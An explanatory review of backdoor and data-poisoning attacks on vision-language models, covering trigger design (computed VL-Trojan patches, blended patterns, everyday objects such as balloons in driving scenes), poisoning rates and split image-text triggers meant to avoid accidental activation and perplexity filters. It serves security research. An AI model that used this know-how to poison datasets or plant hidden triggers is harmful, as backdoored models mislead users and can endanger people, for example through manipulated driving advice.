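# Backdoor attacks on large vision-language models through poisoned training data

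## Vision-language models, poisoned training data and backdoors

A large vision-language model (LVLM) takes an image and text as input and replies in text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about medical scans and describe road scenes. Two well-known open families are LLaVA, from researchers in Wisconsin, at Microsoft and at Columbia University, and Qwen-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers build an LVLM from existing parts, then train it on examples that each contain an image, an instruction and the desired response. Much of this data comes from outside sources, including web scrapes, public repositories and text written by other AI models. An attacker who gets altered examples into the training data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model answers normally on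 all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

### From an image and a question to a reply

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first LLaVA, which has three parts. The first is the vision encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. The encoder turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, called features. The second is the connector, which in this version is a single matrix *W*. It multiplies the features so that each list has the same length as the language model's word vectors. The third is the language model, Vicuna.

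*Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of cats with the question "What are those?" The encoder and connector turn the photograph into a row of vectors, and each word of the question also becomes a vector. The model joins the two rows end to end, and the language model processes them as one sequence and replies "two cats". The joined sequence has no labels showing which vectors came from the picture and which came from words, so an image vector that closely resembles a word's vector can act much as the word would.

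The language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For an image *I*, an instruction *x* and a reply *y* of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

$$p(y \mid I, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. If the model gives "two" a probability of 0.8 and then "cats" a probability of 0.9, the reply "two cats" has a probability of 0.72.

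In visual grounding, a vision-language model locates the object that a text describes, usually by giving the coordinates of a box around it. Attackers have also learned to falsify these coordinates.

### Visual instruction tuning

Visual instruction tuning trains the model on a dataset *D* of images, instructions and desired responses. It adjusts the parameters *θ* to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(I,x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I, x)$$

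In the cat example, the loss is −(ln 0.8 + ln 0.9), or about 0.33. If the model had given "cats" a probability of only 0.1, the loss would be about 2.5, and training would push that probability up. Only the tokens of the response and the marker that ends it count towards the loss. Poisoning works because training treats any text in the response slot as correct.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they changed only *W*, using 595,000 captioned images. In the second, they changed both *W* and the language model, using 158,000 instruction examples. The encoder stayed frozen in both stages, meaning that its parameters did not change. A text-only version of GPT-4 had written the responses in the instruction examples from captions and box coordinates, without access to the images.

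Most open LVLMs share this layout. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists thirteen, all with an encoder, a connector and a language model. The connector is a single linear layer in MiniGPT-4, a small neural network in LLaVA-1.5, and a set of extra attention layers that feed image information into the language model in OpenFlamingo. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts, with a connector that compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token.

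Practice differs more on whether to freeze the encoder. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, describe freezing it as the current habit in fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-VL is an exception, since its developers trained all three parts together in the second stage, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Someone who later fine-tunes that model may still freeze the encoder, as in the default set-up of *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on LVLMs. Training cannot teach a frozen encoder to detect a trigger, so an attacker needs a trigger that already changes the features the encoder produces.

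### What makes a behaviour a backdoor

A backdoored model meets two conditions. On clean inputs it gives its normal reply, and on inputs that carry the trigger it gives the target output, the response that the attacker wants. To get there, the attacker supplies poisoned examples that pair the trigger with the target output. Training then minimises a clean part plus a poisoned part. With sums in place of the averages in *BackdoorVLM*, the formula is:

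$$\min_\theta \sum_{(I,x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} \ell_c\big(f_\theta(I,x),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(I',x',y')\in D_{\text{poisoned}}} \ell_p\big(f_\theta(I',x'),\,y'\big)$$

The primed symbols are the triggered image, the triggered instruction and the target output. An attacker who only contributes data cannot change the loss functions $\ell_c$ and $\ell_p$ or the weight *λ*. Both losses are then the ordinary tuning loss and *λ* is 1, so the victim's own training implants the backdoor. Because the target output appears in the data only with the trigger, a model can lower both sums at once by learning to produce that output when the trigger is present, without changing its other behaviour.

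The poisoning rate is the share of poisoned examples in the training set, but authors calculate it differently. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) split the trigger into an image part and a text part. They also add negative examples, which contain only one part of the trigger and keep the normal response. Their rate counts only the examples with the full trigger. At a stated rate of 10%, with as many negative examples of each kind as full-trigger examples, the attacker adds examples equal to 30% of the original dataset.

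### What the attacker can see and change

In a data-level attack, the attacker can only contribute training examples. *CBV* (2026) assumes the least informed attacker of this kind, who posts a poisoned dataset on a public repository and knows nothing about the architecture, parameters or training of the models that will use it. Other papers assume an attacker who knows more about the victim model but still controls only the training examples they contribute. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VL-Trojan*, assume an attacker who has the victim's vision encoder but neither its connector nor its language model. This is a fair assumption for the many LVLMs built on a public CLIP encoder. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, also test an attacker who doesn't have the victim's encoder and computes the poisoned images on a different open LVLM. An encoder that stands in for the victim's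 is called a surrogate encoder.

Papers use the usual labels for an attacker's knowledge (white-, grey- and black-box) inconsistently. For Ye and colleagues, a grey-box attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters, and a black-box attacker can still query the model and see its outputs. Xu and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean full access to the encoder. The black-box attacker in *CBV* cannot query the model because the victim has not trained it yet.

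In a training-level attack, the attacker trains the model and releases it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) allow this attacker to add data, change the learning settings or write the parameters by hand. Attacks on LVLMs mostly use this extra control to change the loss. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents two such attacks. TrojVLM adds a loss term that keeps triggered replies coherent and faithful to the image. VLOOD uses separate loss terms for normal behaviour and for the link between triggered replies and their images, and adjusts the balance between them during training. The VLOOD attacker has no access to the model's original training data and uses images from elsewhere, so control over training does not imply better access to data.

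A stated threat model can also include more attacker control than the method needs. Huang and colleagues assume a dishonest provider who controls the whole training process, but their method changes only the dataset, so *BackdoorVLM* lists it as a data-level attack. The distinction matters to defenders because the victim of a data-level attack has the poisoned examples to inspect, while the victim of a training-level attack may have only the model's parameters.

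### Poisoning without a trigger, and adversarial images

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, define two kinds of poisoning side by side. Targeted poisoning makes a model misclassify one particular image. A backdoor makes it misclassify any image that carries the attacker's patch. *Shadowcast* applies triggerless poisoning to LVLMs and widens it from one image to a whole subject. After training on the poisoned data, LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) takes ordinary photographs of Donald Trump for Joe Biden, or describes junk food as healthy. Xu and colleagues report that as few as 50 poisoned examples can be enough. Nobody has to add anything to the input, so the attack reaches every user who asks about the subject. The price is that anyone who tests the model on that subject will see the fault, while a backdoor would pass the same test. (The terms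 are not settled: *BackdoorVLM* includes *Shadowcast* as a "semantic backdoor".)

An attacker makes an adversarial image by computing a change to the pixels that causes an already trained model to produce a wrong output, without tampering with its training. Gu and colleagues compare such images to bugs in a model that nobody has sabotaged. The attacker has to find a pattern that happens to work on that model, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger first and train the model to respond to it.

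AnyDoor, which its inventors call a "test-time backdoor", looks like a hybrid. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, compute a single perturbation *δ* that works on any image, for instance as a film stuck to a robot's camera. With *δ* in place the model answers ordinary questions normally, but a question with a trigger phrase yields the target output. They find *δ* from *K* sample images and questions:

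$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\,w_1\,\ell\big(f(I_k+\delta,\,x'_k),\,y'\big) + w_2\,\ell\big(f(I_k+\delta,\,x_k),\,f(I_k,x_k)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards the target output *y′* when the question carries the trigger, and the second rewards the model's usual answer when it does not; $w_1$ and $w_2$ weight the two terms. This objective is nearly the same as the backdoor loss, but the attacker adjusts the pixels *δ* and leaves the parameters *θ* unchanged. On LLaVA-1.5, with 40 sample pairs, a narrow border of noise around the image produced the target output for 89.5% of 200 triggered questions from VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs. Noise spread across the whole image, changing pixel values by at most 32 on the 0–255 scale, produced it for 52.5%.

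Like a backdoor, AnyDoor lets the attacker set up the harm at one time and trigger it at another, but it doesn't change the model. The trigger phrase does nothing once the film is removed from the camera, so by the definition above AnyDoor is an adversarial attack with delayed activation. Inspecting the training data or parameters could not reveal it. Lu and colleagues can also change the phrase or the target by computing a new *δ*. Changing the target of an ordinary backdoor means poisoning the data and training the model again, as *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) points out. That paper proposes a backdoor in which the trigger itself specifies the output.

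Wang and colleagues use an adversarial image to trigger a planted backdoor, which makes the distinction between the two harder to draw. They start with a model that already has a text backdoor and whose trigger word they know. They then alter an image so that one of its vectors matches the vector of that word. The altered image activates the backdoor even though the question is clean and no images were poisoned.

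### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that yield the target output. Papers define success differently, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. Liang and colleagues count a wrong caption as a success if the target word appears anywhere in it, while *BackdoorVLM* requires an exact match when the target is a fixed refusal. Careful studies also report the rate for inputs without the trigger, which should be close to zero.

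The false trigger rate (FTR) is a further measure for composite triggers, which have an image part and a text part. It is the share of inputs with only part of the trigger that still produce the target output. Huang and colleagues exclude inputs whose correct reply contains the target, such as a photograph of a banana when the target word is "banana".

Suppose that three models have each come out of an attack with a composite trigger and the target "banana". The numbers are invented.

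| | Both parts (ASR) | Text part only (FTR) | Image part only (FTR) | No trigger | Correct answers on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 75% |
| Model B | 98% | 96% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Model C | 98% | 97% | 98% | 97% | 2% |

Judged by ASR alone, the attacks are equally good, but only model A has the backdoor that the attacker designed. Model B has an ordinary text backdoor in which the image part has no effect, and a user who happens to type the text part will expose it. Model C is broken and outputs "banana" for nearly everyone. Real attacks can produce models that partly resemble model B. When Huang and colleagues attacked LLaMA-7B, fitted with an image adapter, at a stated poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR on visual questions was 88.97%, but the text part alone succeeded 21.88% of the time.

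The last column of the table shows usefulness on clean inputs, measured by accuracy for visual questions and usually by CIDEr for captions. CIDEr scores how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same image, so it is sensitive to style. In *BackdoorVLM*, the CIDEr score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 37.6 to about 138 after fine-tuning on poisoned data, while its score on visual questions fell from 83.1 to 81.7. The CIDEr score rose because fine-tuning had changed the form of the model's answers, not because the poison had made it better at captioning. The fair comparison is with a model that had the same fine-tuning on clean data. The test should also include images. For one of their two image datasets, Huang and colleagues measured usefulness with MMLU, a text-only exam, which could not have revealed damage to the model's vision.

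### From street signs to instruction-tuned models

Backdoor attacks are older than LVLMs. In 2017 Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of US street signs that mistook stop signs with a particular sticker for speed limit signs. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, so a customer who tested it on held-out photographs would have accepted it. When they retrained the network on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. They were concerned about attacks by the supplier, at a time when many users outsourced training or downloaded trained networks.

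Carlini and Terzis shifted attention to the training data of models like CLIP, which consists of captioned web images that no person has reviewed. They added 300 patched images with misleading captions to a set of 3 million (0.01%), and their backdoor succeeded about half the time. Without a trigger, three poisoned examples were enough to change the label of one chosen image in 40% of trials. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that backdooring a classifier trained on labelled images usually requires poisoning 1% to 10% of the data. It also reports that general-purpose outlier detection finds the poisoned CLIP examples with high accuracy, so an attack can be detected even when the poisoning rate is low.

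An LVLM generates text, whereas CLIP only scores how well an image and a text match. The LVLM's tuning set is also far smaller than a web scrape and usually cleaner. Huang and colleagues tested their composite triggers on such data in October 2023. Four months later, Liang and colleagues attacked the instruction tuning of OpenFlamingo, an open LVLM with a frozen CLIP encoder. Their attacker knew that encoder and altered 116 examples, 0.5% of the tuning set. The ASR on captions for COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, was 99.82%. CIDEr on clean images was 87.19, compared with 87.17 for a model tuned the same way without the attack.

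## Planting a trigger through the fine-tuning dataset

In the basic data-level attack, the attacker picks some examples from a visual instruction dataset, adds a trigger to the image or instruction in each, replaces the response with the target output, and mixes the altered examples back in. When someone downloads the published dataset, as in the scenario of *CBV*, and fine-tunes a model on it in the ordinary way, the model learns to produce the target output when the trigger appears.

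A training example might contain a photograph of a dog on a beach and an instruction to describe it. The poisoned version adds a small square of noise to one corner of the photograph and changes the response to "The image depicts a photo of a banana", the target sentence that Liang and colleagues used in VL-Trojan. The model learns little from one such example, since it could lower its loss by memorising that particular dog. When a hundred photographs of different things are poisoned this way, the square is the only feature that they all share and the clean examples lack, so it becomes the best predictor of the banana sentence.

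Clean examples teach the model to produce the target output only when the trigger is present. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to recommend sudden acceleration whenever a football lay in the road. When they trained it on poisoned examples alone, it recommended acceleration for every test image, with or without a football. After they added the clean original of each poisoned image with its normal reply, only 0.5% of football-free images produced the target output, but the attack success rate (ASR) also fell from 100% to 65.2%. In a data-level attack, the victim's own dataset supplies these clean examples.

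### Patches and whole-image patterns

A patch trigger overwrites a small region of the image. A blended trigger mixes a faint second picture into every pixel. For an image *I* and a trigger picture *p*, the two operations are:

$$I'_{\text{patch}} = (1-m)\odot I + m\odot p \qquad\qquad I'_{\text{blended}} = (1-a)\,I + a\,p$$

The mask *m* is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and *a* sets the strength of the blend. With *a* = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 200 that lies under a pattern pixel of brightness 50 becomes 170. A patch is easy to see but leaves most of the photograph unchanged, while a blend adds a faint second picture across the whole image.

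Trigger patches can cover less than 0.8% of the image, as in TrojVLM, the training-level attack described in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*. The attack worked with black, white and red squares, with barely visible noise, and with patches at random positions. But an attacker who can only add a few examples to a dataset has a harder job, because the TrojVLM attacker also rewrites the loss function, and the tests included poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

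Older work on image classifiers also produced triggers that are hard to see. ISSBA hides a different faint signal in each image, SIG adds a wave pattern, and FTrojan changes the image's frequency components. If all of a classifier's layers are trained on the poisoned data, the early layers can learn to detect such signals. An LVLM's vision encoder can't learn this when it is frozen, because fine-tuning doesn't update its weights.

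### Two replies to nearly the same input

Liang and colleagues found that a frozen image encoder makes it harder to plant a backdoor in OpenFlamingo. During instruction tuning, the victim freezes the encoder and the language model and trains only the layers that connect them. When the researchers plotted the features of clean and triggered images, the two groups separated with a trainable encoder but largely overlapped with a frozen one. With a frozen encoder, training therefore rewards two different replies to nearly the same input.

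An extreme case makes the problem clear. Suppose that a patch leaves the features exactly as they were, and that a share *ρ* of the training examples have the banana reply. The model cannot tell the poisoned examples apart, so it has to settle on one probability *q* of starting that reply. Its average loss at that point is:

$$-\rho \ln q - (1-\rho)\ln(1-q)$$

This is smallest when *q* = *ρ*. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the model would start the banana reply with a probability of 0.5%, with or without the patch, and further training would not help. Real patches leave at least some trace in the features, so how hard the trigger is to learn depends on how strong that trace is.

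The VL-Trojan attacker gets around it by computing a patch to which the frozen encoder already responds strongly. A small generator network produces the patch, and the attacker adjusts the generator before the victim trains anything. Write $v_i$ for the encoder's features of clean image *i*, $v'_i$ for the features of the same image with the patch, and $t_i$ for CLIP's features of the correct caption, all scaled to length 1. The first loss term, averaged over *N* images, is:

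$$L_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(v'_i\cdot v_i + v'_i\cdot t_i\big)$$

Each product is a cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Lowering $L_1$ pushes the triggered image away from its original and from the meaning of its caption. The second term draws the triggered images together:

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} v'_i\cdot v'_{i+1}$$

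$L_2$ compares neighbours in a shuffled batch, so over many batches each triggered image moves closer to all the others. The generator minimises a weighted sum of $L_1$ and $L_2$. With $L_1$ alone, the patch might move an image of a dog in one direction and an image of a street in another, and the connecting layers would have to link several scattered groups to the same reply. Adding $L_2$ leaves them a single group to learn. The attacker needs only the images chosen for poisoning to compute the patch, which limits the resources required.

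### VL-Trojan against older triggers

In the OpenFlamingo test with 116 poisoned image descriptions, Liang and colleagues compared VL-Trojan with five older triggers on COCO and on Flickr-30K, a second collection of photographs.

| Trigger | ASR on COCO | ASR on Flickr-30K |
|---|---|---|
| VL-Trojan (image and text) | 99.82% | 99.90% |
| Plain patch | 37.30% | 52.80% |
| Blended picture | 30.72% | 24.50% |
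| ISSBA | 10.36% | 12.10% |
| SIG | 0.88% | 0.20% |
| FTrojan | 0.78% | 0.10% |

The 99.82% comes from combining a computed patch with a text trigger. The patch alone reached 99.94% on COCO, so the text added nothing here. It is useful when the attacker does not have the victim model's encoder. For all six attacks, CIDEr scores on clean COCO images were between 86 and 90, close to the score without an attack, so nobody could have used them to tell which backdoors had worked.

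To test the two loss terms separately, the researchers halved the poison to 0.25%, or 58 examples, on the 3-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo. On COCO, a patch computed with $L_1$ alone reached 88.96%, one computed with $L_2$ alone reached 16.64%, and one computed with both reached 96.68%. The plain patch reached only 0.66% at this poisoning rate. Separating the poisoned images from the clean ones had a much larger effect than grouping them tightly, as the argument about overlapping features predicts, since a tight group is of little use if it sits among the clean images.

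If 116 examples are 0.5% of the dataset, the dataset holds about 23,200 examples, and 0.1% is about 23. With 23 poisoned examples, VL-Trojan still had an ASR above 80%, while the ASR of the older triggers was close to zero. A reviewer who read 200 randomly chosen examples would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the 116 poisoned examples, but an 18% chance of seeing one if there were 23.

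The size of VL-Trojan's advantage is less certain. The preprint's lead of 62.52 points is the gap to the plain patch on COCO (99.82 minus 37.30). On Flickr-30K the same gap is 47.10 points. The abstract of the 2025 journal version by Liang and colleagues gives a lead of 15.68 points and doesn't explain the change. If that lead is over a single baseline, the baseline's ASR could be as high as 84.32%, since ASR cannot exceed 100%. The change may be partly due to a wider set of tests, because the journal abstract mentions robustness across architectures and the preprint's does not. A stronger baseline would also reduce the lead. In either case, the preprint's 62.52 points is a poor guide to how far ordinary triggers trail a computed one.

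### Text and image triggers in BackdoorVLM

*BackdoorVLM*, a benchmark released in November 2025 by researchers in Shanghai, Singapore and Melbourne, tests many triggers under the same conditions. The researchers combined 20,000 clean examples from captions, visual questions and longer dialogues with either 200 poisoned examples (about 1%) or 1,000 (about 5%). They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for two epochs (passes through the data), keeping the encoder frozen and training the connector and language model. The benchmark covers twelve attack methods and five kinds of target output, including a fixed refusal, an unwanted sentence after a correct answer, one object named in place of another, and a description of a different picture.

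These are the success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B for those four targets:

| Trigger | Rate | Fixed refusal | Added sentence | Swapped object | Different picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in the instruction | 1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.0% | 98.4% |
| Small noise patch | 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| Small noise patch | 5% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 71.7% | 65.4% |
| Blended picture | 1% | 97.3% | 93.5% | 70.2% | 93.8% |
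| Blended picture | 5% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 98.1% |
| SIG wave pattern | 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.1% | 8.6% |
| SIG wave pattern | 5% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 68.3% | 92.3% |

At the 1% rate, text triggers of a single word, several words or a whole sentence all succeeded at least 97.6% of the time on both models for three of these targets. The swapped object was harder, with the sentence trigger succeeding only 18.2% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In that case, 8.1% of inputs without the trigger also produced the wrong object.

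The architecture may explain why text triggers are easier to plant than image triggers. The instruction goes directly into the language model, which the victim is training, while an image trigger must first pass through a frozen encoder that may not preserve it. *BackdoorVLM* attributes the difference to LVLMs giving more weight to instructions than to visual evidence. Both factors may well contribute.

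When the patch was used to swap an object's name at a 1% poisoning rate, the model named the wrong object for 17.1% of triggered inputs, but also for 11.2% of clean ones. It had learned that the wrong name was sometimes correct, but not when. The calculation for indistinguishable features predicts roughly this result if the relevant share is the share of poisoned examples among questions about that object. At 5%, the clean figure fell to 0.1% and the triggered one rose to 71.7%, so by then the model had learned to associate the wrong name with the patch.

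*BackdoorVLM* suggests that the blended picture did so much better than the patch at 1% because part of the pattern may be enough to trigger the backdoor. In heat maps of two example photographs, the backdoored LLaVA's attention was concentrated on the patch but spread widely over the blended image. A pattern that covers the whole picture also affects many more of the encoder's features. The advantage is not general, though. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B the blended picture achieved 64.3% for the refusal and 29.9% for the added sentence, and on OpenFlamingo it did worse than the plain patch.

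Longer training can partly make up for a small amount of poison. When 1% of the data was poisoned and training ran for up to five epochs, the patch trigger's ASR rose within the first few epochs for targets that concern wording, but visual targets stayed unreliable. The failure at 1% therefore depends on the training schedule. At lower rates, ordinary triggers seem to stop working entirely. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), patch, blended and ISSBA triggers all had an ASR of 0% on LLaVA-7B when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. At the same rate, however, VL-Trojan's computed trigger worked on OpenFlamingo most of the time.

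### Everyday objects as triggers

A trigger can be an ordinary object. A frozen encoder already represents footballs and balloons distinctly because it was trained on photographs that contain them, so an attacker does not need to compute a trigger pattern. Ni and colleagues chose such objects for BadVLMDriver, an attack on LVLMs that advise self-driving cars. They used an image-editing model to insert a traffic cone, balloon, football, rose or fire hydrant into road scenes, and a language model to rewrite the normal driving advice to recommend sudden braking or acceleration. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 on 3,000 of these examples and the 3,000 clean originals.

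On held-out road scenes with an inserted balloon, LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration 89.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the unedited scenes. The inserted fire hydrant was the weakest trigger for this target, at 57.8%. In a test on 100 real photographs of people holding a balloon, the attack succeeded on 92%, so the model had learned to react to balloons and not merely to traces of the editing software. Someone standing by the road with a balloon can therefore trigger the backdoor, perhaps unknowingly, without anyone tampering with the camera or the image file.

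Ni and colleagues poisoned half the training set, far more than a contributor to a shared dataset could expect to poison unnoticed. They assume that the attacker trains the model and supplies it to the car maker, although *BackdoorVLM* lists the attack as data-level. When they used a single fixed sentence as the response instead of rewritten advice, the model advised accelerating in 82.7% of scenes without a football. They suspect that it overfits to simple, fixed responses. But in *BackdoorVLM*, a fixed refusal at a 1% poisoning rate never appeared on clean inputs, so a fixed response seems to cause this problem mainly when it makes up much of the training data.

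### Which parts the victim has to train

If a frozen encoder makes image triggers harder to learn, freezing more of the model might seem to be a defence. *BackdoorVLM* includes a test of this with the small noise patch at 5%, on what its clean scores indicate is LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Parts trained | Fixed refusal | Added sentence | Swapped object | Different picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder only | 99.8% | 86.8% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
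| Language model only | 99.6% | 91.6% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and connector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| Whole model | 99.9% | 100.0% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

Training either the encoder or the language model alone was enough for the refusal target. For the other targets, training the encoder worked better for making the model describe a different picture, while training the language model worked better for changing one word in an otherwise accurate reply. Small gaps are weak evidence, however, because the benchmark's test of poisoning rates appears to repeat the third row's set-up, and its results differ from that row's by up to seven points.

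The table has no row for training the connector alone, but other experiments tested this. VL-Trojan trained only the connecting layers of OpenFlamingo, and the attack succeeded nearly every time. BadVLMDriver also kept the language model of MiniGPT-4 frozen. Across the five objects and two driving actions, MiniGPT-4's ASR ranged from 57.1% to 78.7%, lower on average than that of LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was trainable. Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to LLaVA-1.5's extra trainable parameters. Even MiniGPT-4's single-layer connector can therefore carry a backdoor when the encoder already distinguishes the trigger.

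Instead of full fine-tuning, many users train small add-on matrices, a method called LoRA. The official recipe for LLaVA-1.6 combines LoRA on the language model with a frozen encoder, according to *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*. This setup gives no protection either. With LoRA on the language model and connector, the patch in *BackdoorVLM* reached 99.5% for the refusal and 93.6% for the different picture. The second figure is well above the 59.5% for ordinary training of the same parts, though the two methods may work best with different settings.

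### The number or the share of poisoned examples

Nearly all of these papers report poisoning as a percentage of the dataset, but the number of poisoned examples may be a better measure of what an attacker needs. If an attack requires 1% of the data, the attacker must supply 200 examples for a dataset of 20,000 and 10,000 for a dataset of a million. If 200 examples are enough at any size, a larger dataset is no harder to poison.

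The best evidence on how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs comes from a study of text models by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in which a trigger preceded gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

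Their fine-tuning tests are closer to the situation of an LVLM. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a trigger was present, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. All three needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the ASR above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern with a different target behaviour. For the GPT-3.5-turbo results, Souly and colleagues fitted a curve with *n* training examples, of which *b* carry the trigger:

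$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\,b}}$$

By this formula, reaching the same ASR takes only about five more poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 than in one of 1,000. The overall trend is more reliable than the exact values, since the formula predicts an 80% ASR with about 32 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset, fewer than the experiments required.

One explanation for why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share is that each training step on a poisoned example strengthens the link between trigger and target, while steps on clean examples, which lack the trigger, do little to weaken it. The pretraining experiments fit this explanation. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned samples into the same training batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of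 separate training steps on poisoned data.

However, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the model is trained. With 1,000 examples in all, it rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Order also matters, since poisoned examples at the very start of fine-tuning were mostly ineffective by the end. Harder behaviours may also need much more poison than making a model output gibberish or German. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) trained a text model with 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. That is about 100 million tokens, over 200 times the poison in 250 of Souly's documents. After instruction tuning, the backdoor succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on only 22.5% of the test cases. The comparison is rough because this was a single training run and the test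 came at a later stage than Souly's.

There is less evidence for LVLMs. In *BackdoorVLM*, the clean set stayed at 20,000 examples while the poisoned set grew from 200 to 1,000, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, as they did in VL-Trojan's test of poisoning rates. Liang and colleagues came closest to testing the two separately in a second experiment, which used a dataset of image pairs with instructions to spot the difference. The 116 poisoned examples made up 0.16% of about 72,500 examples, compared with 0.5% in the first dataset. VL-Trojan's ASR on COCO captions was 99.98%, so the smaller share did not weaken it. The plain patch's ASR fell from 37.30% to 26.80%, while the blended picture's rose from 30.72% to 37.18%. These changes in the weaker triggers are hard to interpret because the two datasets contain different tasks.

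Adding more poisoned examples than the model needs also seems to achieve little. *Phantasia* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a vision-language model answer the attacker's question about an image instead of the user's. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 73.07% on visual questions and 20.42% on captions. Tripling the number of examples raised these rates only to 73.27% and 20.51%, so the low rate on captions was not due to a shortage of examples.

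The rule from text models probably holds for some LVLM triggers but not for others. A trigger word, a football or a computed patch gives the trained layers something distinct to learn, and clean examples barely interfere with it. A faint pattern behind a frozen encoder produces features that overlap with those of clean images, so every clean example pulls the model back towards the normal reply. In the extreme case worked out above, only the poisoned share of the dataset matters. A test would hold the number of poisoned images fixed and vary the amount of clean data, once with a distinct trigger and once with a faint one. Until someone runs it, a defender who inspects a large dataset should not treat a low percentage of poisoned images as safe.

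## Triggers made of an image part and a text part

Any user who happens to type a one-word trigger will expose the backdoor. An attacker can make such accidents rarer by splitting the trigger between a word in the question and a pattern in the image. Suppose one ordinary question in 1,000 contains the word, and one ordinary image in 1,000 contains something the model mistakes for the pattern. If the two are unrelated, only about one input in a million will contain both. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) introduced split triggers for models that combine images and text, and gave reducing accidental activation as the main reason to use them.

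Each part of a split trigger also looks less odd alone. Huang and colleagues tested text-only prompts made up of an instruction and a message, measuring how much the trigger words raised perplexity, a score of how surprising a text is to a language model. In a collection of emotional messages, adding one word to the message raised its perplexity by about 572, and adding two raised it by about 1,294. Putting one word in the instruction and one in the message therefore helps an attacker evade a filter that checks the two separately. It helps much less against a filter that checks the whole prompt, where the split trigger raised perplexity by 27, compared with 31 when both words were in the instruction and 22 when both were in the message. A trigger split between a question and a picture should be harder to catch by perplexity, since the text would contain only one extra word.

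### Dual-Key backdoors

The models that Walmer and colleagues attacked were much smaller than today's LVLMs, with about 23 to 210 million parameters. A frozen object detector extracted features from the image, and a network trained on top of it combined them with the question. The attacker trained and supplied this network but could not alter the detector. The trigger was a small patch in the centre of the image plus one word at the start of the question, and the target answer was "wallet".

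When every poisoned example contained both the word and the patch, the models usually learned to react to the word alone. A model can fit such examples by reacting to the word, to the patch or only to the combination, and training tends to find the easiest rule. Walmer and colleagues therefore divided the poisoned data into three equal groups. One had the full trigger and the target answer, and the other two were negative examples, one with only the word and one with only the patch. Reacting only to the combination is the one rule that fits all three groups. The stated poisoning rate of 1% covered all three, so about 0.33% of the training set paired the full trigger with "wallet".

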